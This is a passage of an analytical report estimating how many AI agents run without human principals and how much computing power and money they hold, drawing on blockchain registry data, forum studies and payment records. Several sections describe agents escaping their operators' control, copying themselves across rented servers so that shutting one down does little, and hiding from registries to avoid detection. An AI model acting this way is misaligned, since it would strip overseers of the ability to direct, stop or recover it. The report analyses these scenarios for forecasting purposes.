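# Forecasting the share of AI capability and wealth held by agents without human principals

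## What counts as an agent without a human principal

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by using an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose and carry out a series of steps, such as searching the web, writing and running code, or paying for a service. Most agents have a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf they act and who can direct them. For example, a shop that runs an agent to answer its customers is that agent's principal, and any money the agent makes goes to the shop.

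In the past few years, developers have begun to give agents control of money, and some researchers expect that a few agents will end up with no principal. Such an agent would sell its work, pay its own bills and keep the difference. Estimates of how many of these agents there could be, and how much computing power and wealth they might hold, depend heavily on which agents they include.

### How an agent holds money

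Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Every step an agent takes requires inference, and somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity, so inference is usually the main cost of keeping an agent going.

Paying that bill is harder for a program than for a person. Banks require a passport or a company registration, and agents have neither, as Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy*. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, has no such requirement. Any program can generate a pair of cryptographic keys, receive funds at an address derived from them, and spend the funds by signing with the private key. A key pair that controls funds is called a wallet. Most crypto tokens swing widely in price, so a program with bills to pay does better with a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to hold it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

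Setting this up takes little skill. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists several ready-made kits, including AgentKit, from the crypto exchange Coinbase, and ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that trade or issue tokens.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) stresses that software was moving money long before AI agents existed. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that executes when its conditions are met, can hold large sums without anyone operating it, but unlike an agent, it follows fixed rules. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, usefully defines an autonomous financial agent as one that runs on one or more language models, keeps financial assets or means of payment from one task to the next, plans and executes transactions itself without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges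 and other agents. This definition excludes rule-following trading bots and assistants that wait for a human to confirm.

Wallets, under this definition, include accounts that a company holds on the agent's behalf and payment credentials that a user has lent to it. An agent that pays with its user's card plainly has a principal, so the search for agents without one narrows to those that hold their own keys.

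### Control, benefit and liability

An AI agent is ownerless if no human or human organisation directs it, can reclaim it, or has a claim on its surplus (whatever it earns beyond its costs). It is ownerless in the strict sense if no human can direct or stop it (control), has a claim on its surplus (benefit), or is legally answerable for it (liability).

Control here means the power to give the agent new instructions, to shut it down as its operator, or to take it and its money back. If owning the hardware also counted as control, no agent would qualify, because every agent runs on hardware that its owner can switch off. A cloud company that closes an agent's account is acting like a landlord evicting a tenant rather than like an employer. Account closures, platform bans and police seizures therefore belong under removal, which is a separate input to any forecast.

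Old instructions do not amount to control either, once nobody can change them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers only agents that keep a goal their developer chose, such as earning steady revenue, and never rewrite it. Such an agent in a sense serves its developer's wishes for as long as it runs, but a developer who cannot change the goal no longer directs the agent.

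Liability is an awkward criterion. Courts do not recognise software as a legal actor, so they look for a developer, deployer or operator. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Formally, then, some human is answerable for nearly every agent, and a test based on formal liability would leave the strict category almost empty. A better test is whether a court could identify and reach a responsible person. There may be no such person after an anonymous release, or after many rounds of copying and self-revision.

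Putting an agent inside a company does not change whether it counts as having a human principal because, as Xu notes, a shell company or trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. A change in the law could make a difference. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited legal personality that would let claimants sue the agent itself and let regulators require it to carry insurance. They worry that people would then use agents to shield themselves from liability, and prefer to let courts freeze an agent's funds while keeping some liability on whoever enabled or profited from the agent.

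The count moves a good deal with the answers. Take six invented agents:

| Agent | Can a human direct or stop it? | Has a human a claim on its surplus? | Is a human answerable for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's purchasing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An art project whose operator keeps the password, but whose income can pay only for its own running | Yes | No | Yes |
| A trading agent whose named developer gave up the keys but still gets a cut | No | Yes | Yes |
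| A trading agent whose anonymous developer gave up the keys but still gets a cut | No | Yes | No |
| An agent whose named developer gave up the keys and takes nothing | No | No | Yes |
| An agent whose anonymous developer gave up the keys and takes nothing | No | No | No |

Nobody controls four of the six, and nobody benefits from three. Two have neither a controller nor a beneficiary, and only one gets a no on every question. Someone counting the "autonomous agents" among the six could therefore defend any figure from one to four.

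Control and benefit matter most for a forecast of wealth. A developer who is liable for an agent but cannot access its wallet does not hold the agent's wealth. An agent that no one controls or benefits from therefore meets the definition of ownerless, even if a court could hold someone liable for it. The strict count, which also requires that no one be liable, serves as a lower bound.

It is also hard to verify that nobody controls an agent. A blockchain shows what a wallet holds but not who has copies of its key, so an outside observer cannot distinguish an agent whose developer deleted the key from one whose developer kept it. A trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a chip that runs code without exposing its secrets to the machine's owner, partly solves this problem. Xu describes how an agent inside one could produce cryptographic proof that its private key had never leaked.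 Without proof of this kind, outsiders have to trust the developer's claim that nobody controls the agent.

### Paying its own way and having no owner

A self-funded agent earns enough to cover its running costs. If its earnings fall short, whoever makes up the difference is its sponsor. Writers often conflate self-funding with ownerlessness, but an agent can have one without the other.

| | Has a principal | Ownerless |
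|---|---|---|
| Earnings do not cover costs | A coding agent on a company's account, with the company as sponsor | An agent whose operator has vanished for good, running on leftover credit or on tokens from strangers |
| Earnings cover costs | An agent that sells articles for more than they cost to write, with its developer collecting the profit | An agent with its own wallet that sells a service, rents its own servers and sends money to nobody |

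Qu and colleagues mention a real-world case similar to the article-selling agent. A developer reported that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Whether the agent was self-funded depends on what the posts cost to produce as well as on what it earned.

The ownerless agent that cannot cover its own costs is probably the least familiar of the four. Its sponsor might be a stranger who sends it tokens because its posts are funny and who has no say in what it does. Many crypto agents raise money by issuing meme coins, tokens that people buy as a joke or a gamble, and it is hard to say whether that money is income or donations.

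Whether an agent funds itself matters to a forecast largely because it affects how long the agent can run. An ownerless agent without earnings stops when its money runs out, so it adds to the count for a few weeks or months. A self-funded agent with an owner can run for years and accumulate wealth, but it adds nothing to the ownerless share.

### Four levels and three wallets

Qu and colleagues call their extreme case a self-sovereign agent and describe four levels leading to it. A Level 1 agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can stop it by killing the process or revoking its credentials.

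At Level 2, the agent holds and spends its own funds and expects to earn at least what it costs to run. It still depends on a particular server, or on an account that a person had to open with proof of identity. Shutting down that instance disables the agent, however much money it has.

A Level 3 agent can rent new servers, move its keys, rules and memory onto them, and resume work there without human help. Once it makes copies faster than others can take them down, shutting down one deployment does little, because the agent persists as a group of instances.

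At Level 4, an agent can also revise its strategies, tools and code as platforms change their rules, test each revision and roll back the bad ones. On this account, a developer can then launch the system and leave it to run on its own, with no single company or administrator directing it. Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but argue that the components do.

These levels describe how hard an agent is to stop, but they are a poor guide to whether it has an owner. An orphaned Level 1 agent may run without a principal until its credit runs out, while a Level 4 agent may send its developer money every day. The same paper also classifies wallets by where the earnings go when an agent makes copies of itself, which is closer to the question of who benefits.

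With independent wallets, each copy controls its own funds and keeps all its revenue. The developer has neither control nor income.

With a shared wallet, all the copies pay into and draw from one pool that the developer set up. The developer benefits directly and can halt the whole operation by emptying the pool.

In the taxed arrangement, which the paper calls a dual wallet, each copy has a private wallet for its operating money and a second wallet that it shares with the developer. When the private balance passes a threshold, the copy transfers part of the excess to the shared wallet. If the threshold is $1,000 and the rate is one half, a copy with $1,400 transfers $200 and keeps $1,200. The developer receives an income but cannot interfere with the copy's operating money.

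Only independent wallets have no human beneficiary. Qu and colleagues expect shared and taxed wallets to appear first because they pay the developer. If they are right, early growth in self-funded agents will add little to the ownerless share, and news of agents that cover their own costs will be weak evidence about that share.

The developer has a claim on the surplus in a taxed wallet, so the agent is not ownerless, even though no human can access the private balance. That balance should count in a forecast of how much money is beyond human reach, but not in a forecast of how much is held by agents that work for nobody. The definition above excludes it, so the ownerless share understates the money that no person can access.

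### Whether a wallet makes an agent autonomous

Some researchers treat having a wallet as the decisive step. Xu argues that agents remain tools as long as they depend on human intermediaries, and that blockchains can end that dependence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists this idea as a misconception.

Allen and colleagues base their argument on two meanings of autonomy. AI researchers call a system autonomous when it acts on its own perception and learning, and does more than follow a fixed program. Blockchain engineers use the word for programs that resist tampering, censorship and shutdown. Allen and colleagues call the first intelligence autonomy and the second execution autonomy, and say that a wallet gives an agent neither. It doesn't make the model more intelligent, and an administrator can still switch off the server the model runs on. The wallet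 does provide automation, because the agent can trade and pay without a human approving each step. Automation doesn't require a blockchain, though, since agents already use conventional financial systems through programming interfaces. The survey does acknowledge that blockchain payments are neutral in the sense that the network can process an agent's transaction on the same terms as a person's.

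The objection succeeds against the claim it targets. This directly affects counting, because a register of agents with wallets lists automated spenders, nearly all of which could have owners. The wallet may even give the owner more control. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the wallet layer as the place where software enforces limits on what an agent may do, obtains a user's consent and logs who authorised which payment.

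The objection has less force against an agent that can move between servers. Qu and colleagues concede the same weakness in their Level 2 agent, which is rich but still tied to a single server, and they rest their case on copying across providers. A wallet is close to necessary for that, because an agent with no money of its own cannot rent a second server, but it is far from sufficient. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with decentralised systems. The remaining dispute is a practical one about how reliably an agent can keep itself running on machines whose owners want to remove it.

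### How an agent comes to have no principal

The simplest route is deliberate release, in which a developer gives the agent a wallet, keeps no copy of the key, and leaves the agent to run on its own. Qu and colleagues think some people will do this as an open-ended experiment, and compare it with the beginnings of Bitcoin and of the free-software project GNU. Others may act from ideology or malice, and anyone who expects legal trouble has a reason to do it anonymously. Two projects have partly done this: Truth Terminal, a chatbot that runs a social-media account and a crypto wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete in a shared environment. Release is the route most likely to make the answer to every question "no", because the developer can set the agent up that way from the start.

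Abandoned agents are harder to classify because their operators could often still log in. The operator loses interest or disappears, and the agent keeps running until its funds run out. On a strict reading of "can reclaim", such an agent still has a principal, though an inattentive one, and becomes ownerless only when the password is lost or the operator cannot return. Many inattentive operators might come back if the tokens their agents hold rose in price.

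An agent escapes if it moves itself or its money beyond its principal's reach against the principal's wishes. The developer still has legal title to the agent, is probably still responsible for it, and wants it back, but can no longer control it or enforce the claim on its surplus. It seems right to count the agent as ownerless while this lasts, and to treat a successful recovery as a removal from the ownerless group.

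When an agent's owner dies or becomes insolvent, the agent usually gets a new owner. Property passes to heirs or creditors, or to the state if there are none, and an executor or liquidator who finds the server password can take over as principal. The agent is left without an owner only if nobody knows it exists or the only copy of the key is lost. Qu and colleagues mention *Daemon*, a 2006 novel about a program that keeps running after its creator dies and recruits people to act for it. In reality, such an agent is more likely to stop running because a card payment fails and its server is shut off.

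### Four shares and their totals

With a rule for which agents count, the ownerless share is a simple fraction. There are four versions, by count, computing power, capital and economic activity:

$$s_N=\frac{N_o}{N}\qquad s_C=\frac{C_o}{C}\qquad s_K=\frac{K_o}{K}\qquad s_Y=\frac{Y_o}{Y}$$

The subscript *o* marks the ownerless agents' part, and the plain letter is the world total with that part included.

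*N* is the number of agents. The natural total is every agent that meets the *SoK* definition, but no census of them exists, and it is unclear what counts as one agent. A Level 3 agent with a thousand running copies could be treated as one lineage or as a thousand agents. Of the four shares, this one is the easiest to inflate and the weakest indicator of power.

*C* is computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, measures it in H100-equivalents. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, according to its specifications, and divides it by the H100's figure, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The database covers only dedicated AI chips from five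 large designers, so it doesn't count a home computer running a small model.

Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The operating stock was closer to 16 million, assuming chips take three months to come online, or 12 million if they take six. The 16 million figure is the better total for *C* because chips can't run agents until they are installed.

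The numerator should measure the computing power an agent uses rather than what it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the operating stock, but owned very few of them. A measure based on ownership would put one of the largest users of AI chips near zero, and it would also miss an ownerless agent running on a rented server. That server would quite likely belong to a very large company, since five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

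*K* is capital, and the most convenient total for it is personal wealth. *Global Wealth Report 2026*, from the Swiss bank UBS, sorts the adults of 56 markets into four bands by net wealth, and the bands add up to about $518 trillion at the end of 2025. UBS puts those markets at over 92 per cent of the world's wealth, so the full total is at most about $563 trillion. InvestmentNews' *Hong Kong dethrones Switzerland as the world's top wealth hub* reports a figure of $333 trillion from the Boston Consulting Group, which appears to cover only financial assets and so to exclude houses and land. Any given holding is a share half as large again when measured against that smaller total. UBS counts what adults own, so the holdings of ownerless agents would have to be added. This makes no difference at present scales, but it would in a scenario where such agents hold a tenth of all wealth.

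*Y* is economic activity. The usual total is world output. The April tables of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put it at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projected $126.3 trillion for 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports that the IMF raised the 2026 figure to more than $128 trillion in its October forecasts.

Output is measured as value added, so the agents' share of it must be measured the same way. An agent that takes in $100,000 and spends $80,000 of it on inference and servers has added $20,000. Most of the other $80,000 counts as value added by the cloud company. Payment volume can't substitute for value added, because two agents can pass the same dollar back and forth repeatedly without producing anything.

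| Share | World total | One per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Count | No census | Unknown |
| Computing power | 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, end of 2025 | 160,000 H100-equivalents |
| Capital | $518 trillion of personal wealth in 56 markets, end of 2025 | $5.2 trillion |
| Economic activity | $128 trillion of output, 2026 | $1.28 trillion |

A chip that runs a weak model counts for as much in *C* as one that runs a strong model. Capability share corrects for this by weighting computing power by model quality:

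$$s_Q=\frac{\sum_{i\in O} q_i\,c_i}{\sum_{i} q_i\,c_i}$$

Here *c* is the computing power that agent *i* uses, *q* is the quality of its model, and *O* is the set of ownerless agents. Suppose those agents use 1 per cent of the computing power and their models score half as high as everyone else's. Their capability share is then 0.005 divided by 0.995, or about 0.5 per cent.

Some discount of this kind is likely. An agent that wants a model nobody can withdraw needs one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Epoch AI describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the leaders, so the discount may be modest. An agent can avoid it by buying inference from a leading laboratory, but the laboratory can then cut it off.

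The hard part is measuring *q*, which has no agreed scale. One candidate is a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. But a model with twice the horizon is not obviously worth twice as much per chip. It is also unclear how to score chips that train models or rank advertisements, and the sums are simpler if they cover only inference. That choice can affect the result as much as the weights do. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025. If the whole industry did the same, leaving research out would roughly double the share of any agent that does only inference.

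### Stocks and flows

Wealth is a stock, measured on a given date, while output is a flow, measured per year. An agent that earns $1 million a year and spends all of it holds no wealth, and one with $1 billion in a wallet that never moves adds nothing to output. Saving connects the two, because whatever an agent earns and does not spend adds to its wealth, which may then grow through investment returns.

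Dividing an agent's payments over a year by world wealth mixes a flow with a stock, and the result is meaningless. The mistake is easy to make and can go unnoticed because the percentages are so small. World personal wealth is about four times a year's world output, so $1 billion is about 0.0002 per cent of wealth and about 0.0008 per cent of output.

Chips are a stock too, but agents mostly rent them by the hour. Sixteen million H100-equivalents running all year supply about 140 billion chip-hours. An agent that rents one H100 for an hour a day uses 365 chip-hours a year, so it counts as one twenty-fourth of a chip.

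The totals also grow at very different speeds. Personal wealth rose 10.8 per cent in dollar terms in 2025, though UBS notes that a weak dollar inflated the figure. Based on the IMF's April tables, world output is on course to rise about 7 per cent in current dollars in 2026. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If an ownerless population held the same amount of money and the same machines through a year like 2025, its share of wealth would fall by about a tenth and its share of computing power by two thirds.

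## How many such agents there are now

Nobody has counted ownerless agents directly. The best starting point is a set of public blockchain registries where developers list their agents under a standard called ERC-8004. The registries hold several hundred thousand entries, but most have no working agent behind them, and most working agents probably belong to somebody. The count therefore has to filter the entries in stages. There are good data on how many agents are registered and how many of those have a valid description, partial data on how many respond when called and hold funds, and almost no data on how many cover their own costs and lack an owner.

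An agent can be ownerless without being self-funded, so the number of self-funded agents doesn't limit the number of ownerless ones.

### What a registration records

The ERC-8004 standard went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and reached other blockchains within days. It provides for three registries on each chain: one for identities, one for client feedback, and one for independent checks of an agent's work.

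To register an agent, someone calls a function on the identity registry, which issues a token of the same type as the NFTs used for digital art. The token can point to a registration file with the agent's name, a description, and the addresses where other software can reach it, but the pointer can also be left empty. The registry also stores a payment wallet address. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), this is the owner's address by default, and changing it requires a signature from the new wallet.

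"Owner" here means whoever holds the token. The holder can sell the token or edit the file, but the token gives no power over the program, which runs on a server elsewhere. No field identifies the person or company behind the agent, who can stop it, or who receives its profits. According to the standard, a registration also doesn't guarantee that the advertised service works.

A validator could use the third registry to publish a trusted execution environment's proof about an agent's key, which might help establish who controls the agent. But Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of this registry on the three chains they studied.

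### From registration to a working service

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and feedback event on Ethereum, Base (a chain that the exchange Coinbase launched) and BNB Smart Chain (BSC) from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registrations. They then fetched the file that each agent pointed to at the end of the period, and counted it as valid if its type field exactly matched the identifier in the standard.

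| | BSC | Base | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 90,145 | 50,985 | 32,343 |
| Pointer still empty | 9% | 37% | 53% |
| Valid file | 83.3% | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 4% | 15% | 3% |
| ".well-known" address resolves | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Applied to the totals, these percentages give about 98,000 agents with a valid file and about 12,000 that also list a service.

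The high figure for BSC is mostly evidence that the registration software there writes valid files. About 81 per cent of agents on BSC have their whole file written into the pointer itself, so anyone can retrieve it for as long as the blockchain exists, whether or not an agent ever ran.

The paper's abstract describes the 12,000 as having a live service endpoint, but the test checked only whether the file declared one. The last row of the table is closer to a test of whether agents respond. It counts the roughly 1,400 agents for which a ".well-known" address resolved. This is a fixed location on a website where software looks for information about the services there. The measure is crude because it can count a static page with no agent behind it and miss an agent that clients reach in some other way.

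The earliest registrations look even worse. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum all appeared within 7.7 hours. By April, 2,144 of them had a pointer, but only 72 of those pointers led to a readable file. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) analysed the same 10,000 and found that 67 listed a service, 628 had any feedback, and 19 had a description, a service, feedback and a registration on another chain. Registrations from a launch-day rush are a poor sample of later ones, but few placeholders turn into agents with time. Xiong and colleagues found that owners who filled in an empty pointer nearly always did so within a day.

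Feedback doesn't establish whether an agent responds, because almost anyone can post it without having used the agent. On each of the three chains, at least 98.7 per cent of the feedback came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

An informal count is far lower, at three live agents among 24,570 registered. It appears in *The AI agency gap*, an article by 0coCeo, an AI agent that is a Claude model and runs a small company on a livestream. The article repeats the count from a social-media post by another AI agent. It doesn't name the chain, define "live" or explain how anyone tested for it. It also doesn't clearly distinguish the three registered agents from three active accounts on the social network Bluesky, one of which is 0coCeo's own. Taken literally, the rate is 0.012 per cent, a hundredth of the share of Ethereum agents whose ".well-known" address resolved. Most entries are dead,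 as the count suggests, but it is too unreliable to use for estimating how many agents are live.

The registries have grown since May. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities on 26 chains on 3 August 2026, 238,206 of them on BSC. But their figures for Base and Ethereum are lower than those Xiong and colleagues reported for May, by a fifth for Base (40,591), even though a running total of registrations can't fall. Jin and colleagues used a public interface to the registries, which may leave some entries out, while the earlier study read the blockchain events directly. Even the easiest filter may therefore be off by perhaps 20 per cent on some chains.

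Jin and colleagues also found 20,922 identities, 5.4 per cent of the total, whose records list an MCP service. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to find and use tools. The share is close to the 7 per cent of identities in the May data that had a valid file and any kind of service. The count is based only on the records, and nobody called the services to see if they worked.

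### One operator, many agents

Registry entries are also a poor way to count operators. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, or 48.3 per cent of the total, and the largest transaction created 182. Xiong and colleagues report that the top 1 per cent of wallets hold 58.5 per cent of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9 per cent on Base. Liu found that only 394 wallets owned the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, and that ten of those wallets held just over half the agents.

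*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, puts the batch-registered share on Ethereum at 61 per cent by 9 June 2026. Four weeks of slow growth can't explain the difference from 48.3 per cent, so the two counts must define a batch differently. The post also labels 32,865 of 34,019 agents "zombies" without defining the term, which leaves 1,154 that showed some activity.

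BSC seems to be the exception. Xiong and colleagues found just 11 batch transactions there, which created 22 agents, and the top 1 per cent of wallets hold only 12.1 per cent. This could suggest tens of thousands of independent owners, but two text templates account for 85.2 per cent of the BSC agents with a usable description, and one unidentified address received 3,200 agents in separate registrations. The blockchain record would look much the same whether a template came from one company with thousands of customers or one person with thousands of wallets.

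A platform that has held many agents' tokens does not necessarily run those agents. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to distinct addresses. Another platform, Olas, holds 605 tokens in a shared contract, and each token is linked to a separate service.

For this count, a batch of 182 agents is better treated as one case. Someone wrote a script, paid the fees and very likely kept the keys. If that person has a claim on one of the agents, they have a claim on all of them.

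### Which agents hold funds or earn their keep

The best evidence on wallets comes from a sample that Jin and colleagues drew from the agents listing MCP services on Celo, Base and BSC. They looked up the payment wallets for 746 identities and found 605 distinct wallets. Of these, 445 had sent at least one successful transaction between 1 January and 1 August 2026. The share was 91 per cent on BSC, 85 per cent on Base and 40 per cent on Celo. Applying each rate to the chain's full list of MCP publishers gives about 10,000 agents with an active wallet.

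This figure is probably too high. An agent's payment wallet is initially set to its owner's address, so many of these wallets may be personal ones that people also use for other things. Registration counts as a transaction, so someone who registered an agent but never ran it could still appear active. The study also measured transactions, not balances. A payment from a wallet shows that it once held money, but not that it still does or that the agent made the payment. The sums look small in any case. The median Base agent with payments clearly traceable to it had received 70 cents, and Doshi estimates in *ERC 8004* that agents manage a total of roughly $69.8 million in assets on blockchains.

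The next filter is whether an agent is self-funded, and there is almost no data on this. Applying the filter requires knowing an agent's income and costs, and the registries record neither. A few reviewers on Base have posted revenue figures for about 225 agents in the feedback field, but anyone except an agent's owner or operator can post such a figure for less than a cent. Xiong and colleagues traced reviewers' wallets back to whoever first funded them and found that 92.6 per cent of scored feedback on Base came from reviewers who shared a funder and were probably working together. Even an accurate revenue figure would not include the agent's inference costs. Qu and colleagues describe the evidence that agents can sustain themselves economically over long periods as limited. The existing evidence comes from trials of individual agents, which can't show how many self-funded agents there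 are.

### Why a missing operator proves little

ERC-8004 has no operator field, so a firm's purchasing agent and an agent with no human principal can leave identical records. An agent could even hold its own token, but as with a wallet, outsiders can't tell who else has the key. A named owner is also weak evidence that a human controls the agent, since the owner may have lost the key or never had access to the server.

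Watching an agent's transactions doesn't establish whether a person controls it. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) started with 1,900 crypto projects carrying an AI label and studied ten investment agents closely. Identifiable teams or collectives ran all ten. Four had public wallets, so the researchers could follow each trade, but they couldn't tell whether software had made it or a person had signed it by hand. Showing that an anonymous agent has no owner is even harder than showing that an agent with a known team and a public wallet acts alone.

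Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. In *I Crawled 101,735 AI Agents*, Survivor Forge reported that 71,995 of the agents crawled there, or 70.8 per cent, had no human operator. The post doesn't explain how Survivor Forge determined whether an agent had an operator.

The accounts that appear to have no operator are probably ones that nobody has claimed. The security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database exposed on the open internet, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a claim token in each agent's record, which a person uses to take ownership of the account. An unclaimed account would probably show no operator, even though somebody created it and is paying for the model behind it. Survivor Forge describes the account with the highest engagement as unclaimed. The totals also fit this explanation. Without the supposedly operator-free accounts, Survivor Forge's data has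 29,740 agents and some 28,700 humans, or about one agent per person. But Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Survivor Forge's data may therefore link each person to only one agent and miss the links to their others.

Some of the accounts may not have been agents. Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to check whether an AI or a human with a script was posting.

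Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, made a more careful attempt using the timing of posts. Moltbook agents typically run on a framework called OpenClaw, which wakes them on a schedule, usually every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, 54.8 per cent scored above 1.0, which Li took as a sign of human prompting, and the rest were ambiguous.

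Even the autonomous 15.3 per cent cannot be counted as ownerless, because an agent can post on its own for weeks while its owner pays the bill. Moltbook accidentally tested whether these agents depended on people when it went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. It reset every agent's credentials, so someone had to reconfigure each agent by hand. Three quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous never reappeared. Those that returned presumably had an operator who noticed the outage. The others may have had inattentive owners or none, but they did not return to the platform without someone to reconfigure them.

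### Agents outside every registry

Registration is voluntary, and an agent that finds its customers through an ordinary website gains little from it. Yu and colleagues list 30,000 agents from one company, Giza, that work inside customers' wallets. Companies also have no reason to put their internal agents on a public blockchain. Leaving out these agents affects the total count much more than the count of ownerless agents, because the missing agents clearly have principals.

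The omission of ownerless agents is more serious, because these agents and the people who release them often have reason to stay off the list. A developer who releases an agent anonymously to avoid liability won't want a public record that investigators can follow, and an agent that has escaped its operator would reveal its location by listing itself. It would still need a wallet to pay for servers, but nothing would mark that wallet as an agent's.

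Commenters on OB-David's post raised a milder version of this objection, arguing that a sparse record on Ethereum might reflect poor visibility more than low activity. OB-David largely agreed, and pointed to Ethereum's high fees and the much greater volume of feedback on Base. Using data from a cheaper chain helps count agents that want customers to find them, but not agents that are hiding, and registration data can't be used to estimate how many of those there are.

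### A range for today

Nobody has yet shown that any running agent is ownerless in the sense used here, so the low end of the range is zero.

The upper estimate takes some guesswork. About 10,000 registered agents have an MCP service and an active wallet. If all of them are working, which is a generous assumption, and 1 per cent have no human who can direct them, reclaim them or collect their surplus, then 100 registered agents are ownerless. If there are another 200 unregistered ones, the total is 300. A reasonable range for the number of ownerless agents running at any one time in the second half of 2026 is therefore zero to about 300. The top of the range would equal less than 0.1 per cent of the number of registered identities.

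The 1 per cent figure is a judgement, since no data set measures this share. It is probably too high. Most people who register an agent hope to make money from it, and an abandoned agent still has a principal as long as its operator could log back in. Abandoned agents also seem to stop quickly. By Survivor Forge's count, which deserves some caution, 93.1 per cent of the agents that joined Moltbook in February had gone silent by March.

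Far fewer agents would be both ownerless and self-funded. Ten would be a high estimate, because one in thirty of those 300 would have to cover its costs, and the typical paid agent on Base has taken in less than a dollar.

The main source of error is the estimate of how many working agents are ownerless. If the fraction is 10 per cent instead of 1, the top of the range rises from 300 to 3,000, and nothing in the public registries could rule that out. An error of a factor of two in the number of working agents would move the top of the range only to 150 or 600.

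## How much money agents handle and hold now

Even a few hundred ownerless agents could matter if they controlled a lot of money. The best data on agents' spending come from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service in stablecoins as part of the request. Every payment leaves a public record on a blockchain, and payments since May 2025 total tens of millions of dollars. AI agents probably account for only a small part of that. There are almost no data on how much money agents hold.

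### How an x402 payment works

Suppose an agent wants some company data that costs one cent.

1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", plus a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer one cent of USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle, and repeats the request with the signature attached.
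4. A facilitator, a service that relays payments, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee, known as gas.
5. The server sends the data.

Coinbase introduced the protocol in May 2025. Software can use it to pay without a person approving each payment, whether or not that software is an AI agent. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-analytics company TRM Labs, points out that a scheduled script and an AI agent leave identical records.

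### Why the count is cheap to inflate

An operator can inflate their payment count by passing the same cent between two wallets a million times. The operator keeps the money, the facilitator pays the gas fees, and nothing on the blockchain shows that one person controls both wallets. Operators have an incentive to do this because public indexes rank services by the number of payments they complete, and some crypto projects use these counts to promote their tokens.

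*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that gas fees for all 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026 totalled about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent per payment. One operator, lnpay, ran 31.6 million payments through its hub at a net cost of less than $7,000, because 98 per cent of the money went back to the wallet that had supplied it.

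Payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging a fee per payment on 1 January 2026. Some of the busiest operators were winding down at about the same time, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

### What survives when researchers trace the payments

Blockchains don't label x402 payments. On Base, the USDC contract emits a particular event whenever someone uses a signed authorisation, but many other businesses use these authorisations too. Ling and colleagues therefore counted a transfer only if it triggered the event and came through one of 30 known facilitators. This gave them a total of $44.1 million, compared with the $772 million they would have got by using the event alone.

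The blockchain lists the facilitator as the sender of each transaction, so the researchers treated the wallet that signed the authorisation as the payer, and checked that the money had left that wallet. They then grouped wallets that probably had the same operator, either because they shared a funder that served almost nobody else or because their addresses shared an improbable pattern of characters. Being funded by the same exchange didn't count, since exchanges send money to many unrelated customers.

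Ling and colleagues sorted the payments into three groups, relying mainly on whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own cluster. Investigators of fake trading usually look for identical amounts and regular timing, but an honest agent that buys data at a fixed price produces both.

| Group | What the record shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer paid itself, or no money ever left the cluster | 21.2% | 54.1% |
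| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one cluster, which isn't fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
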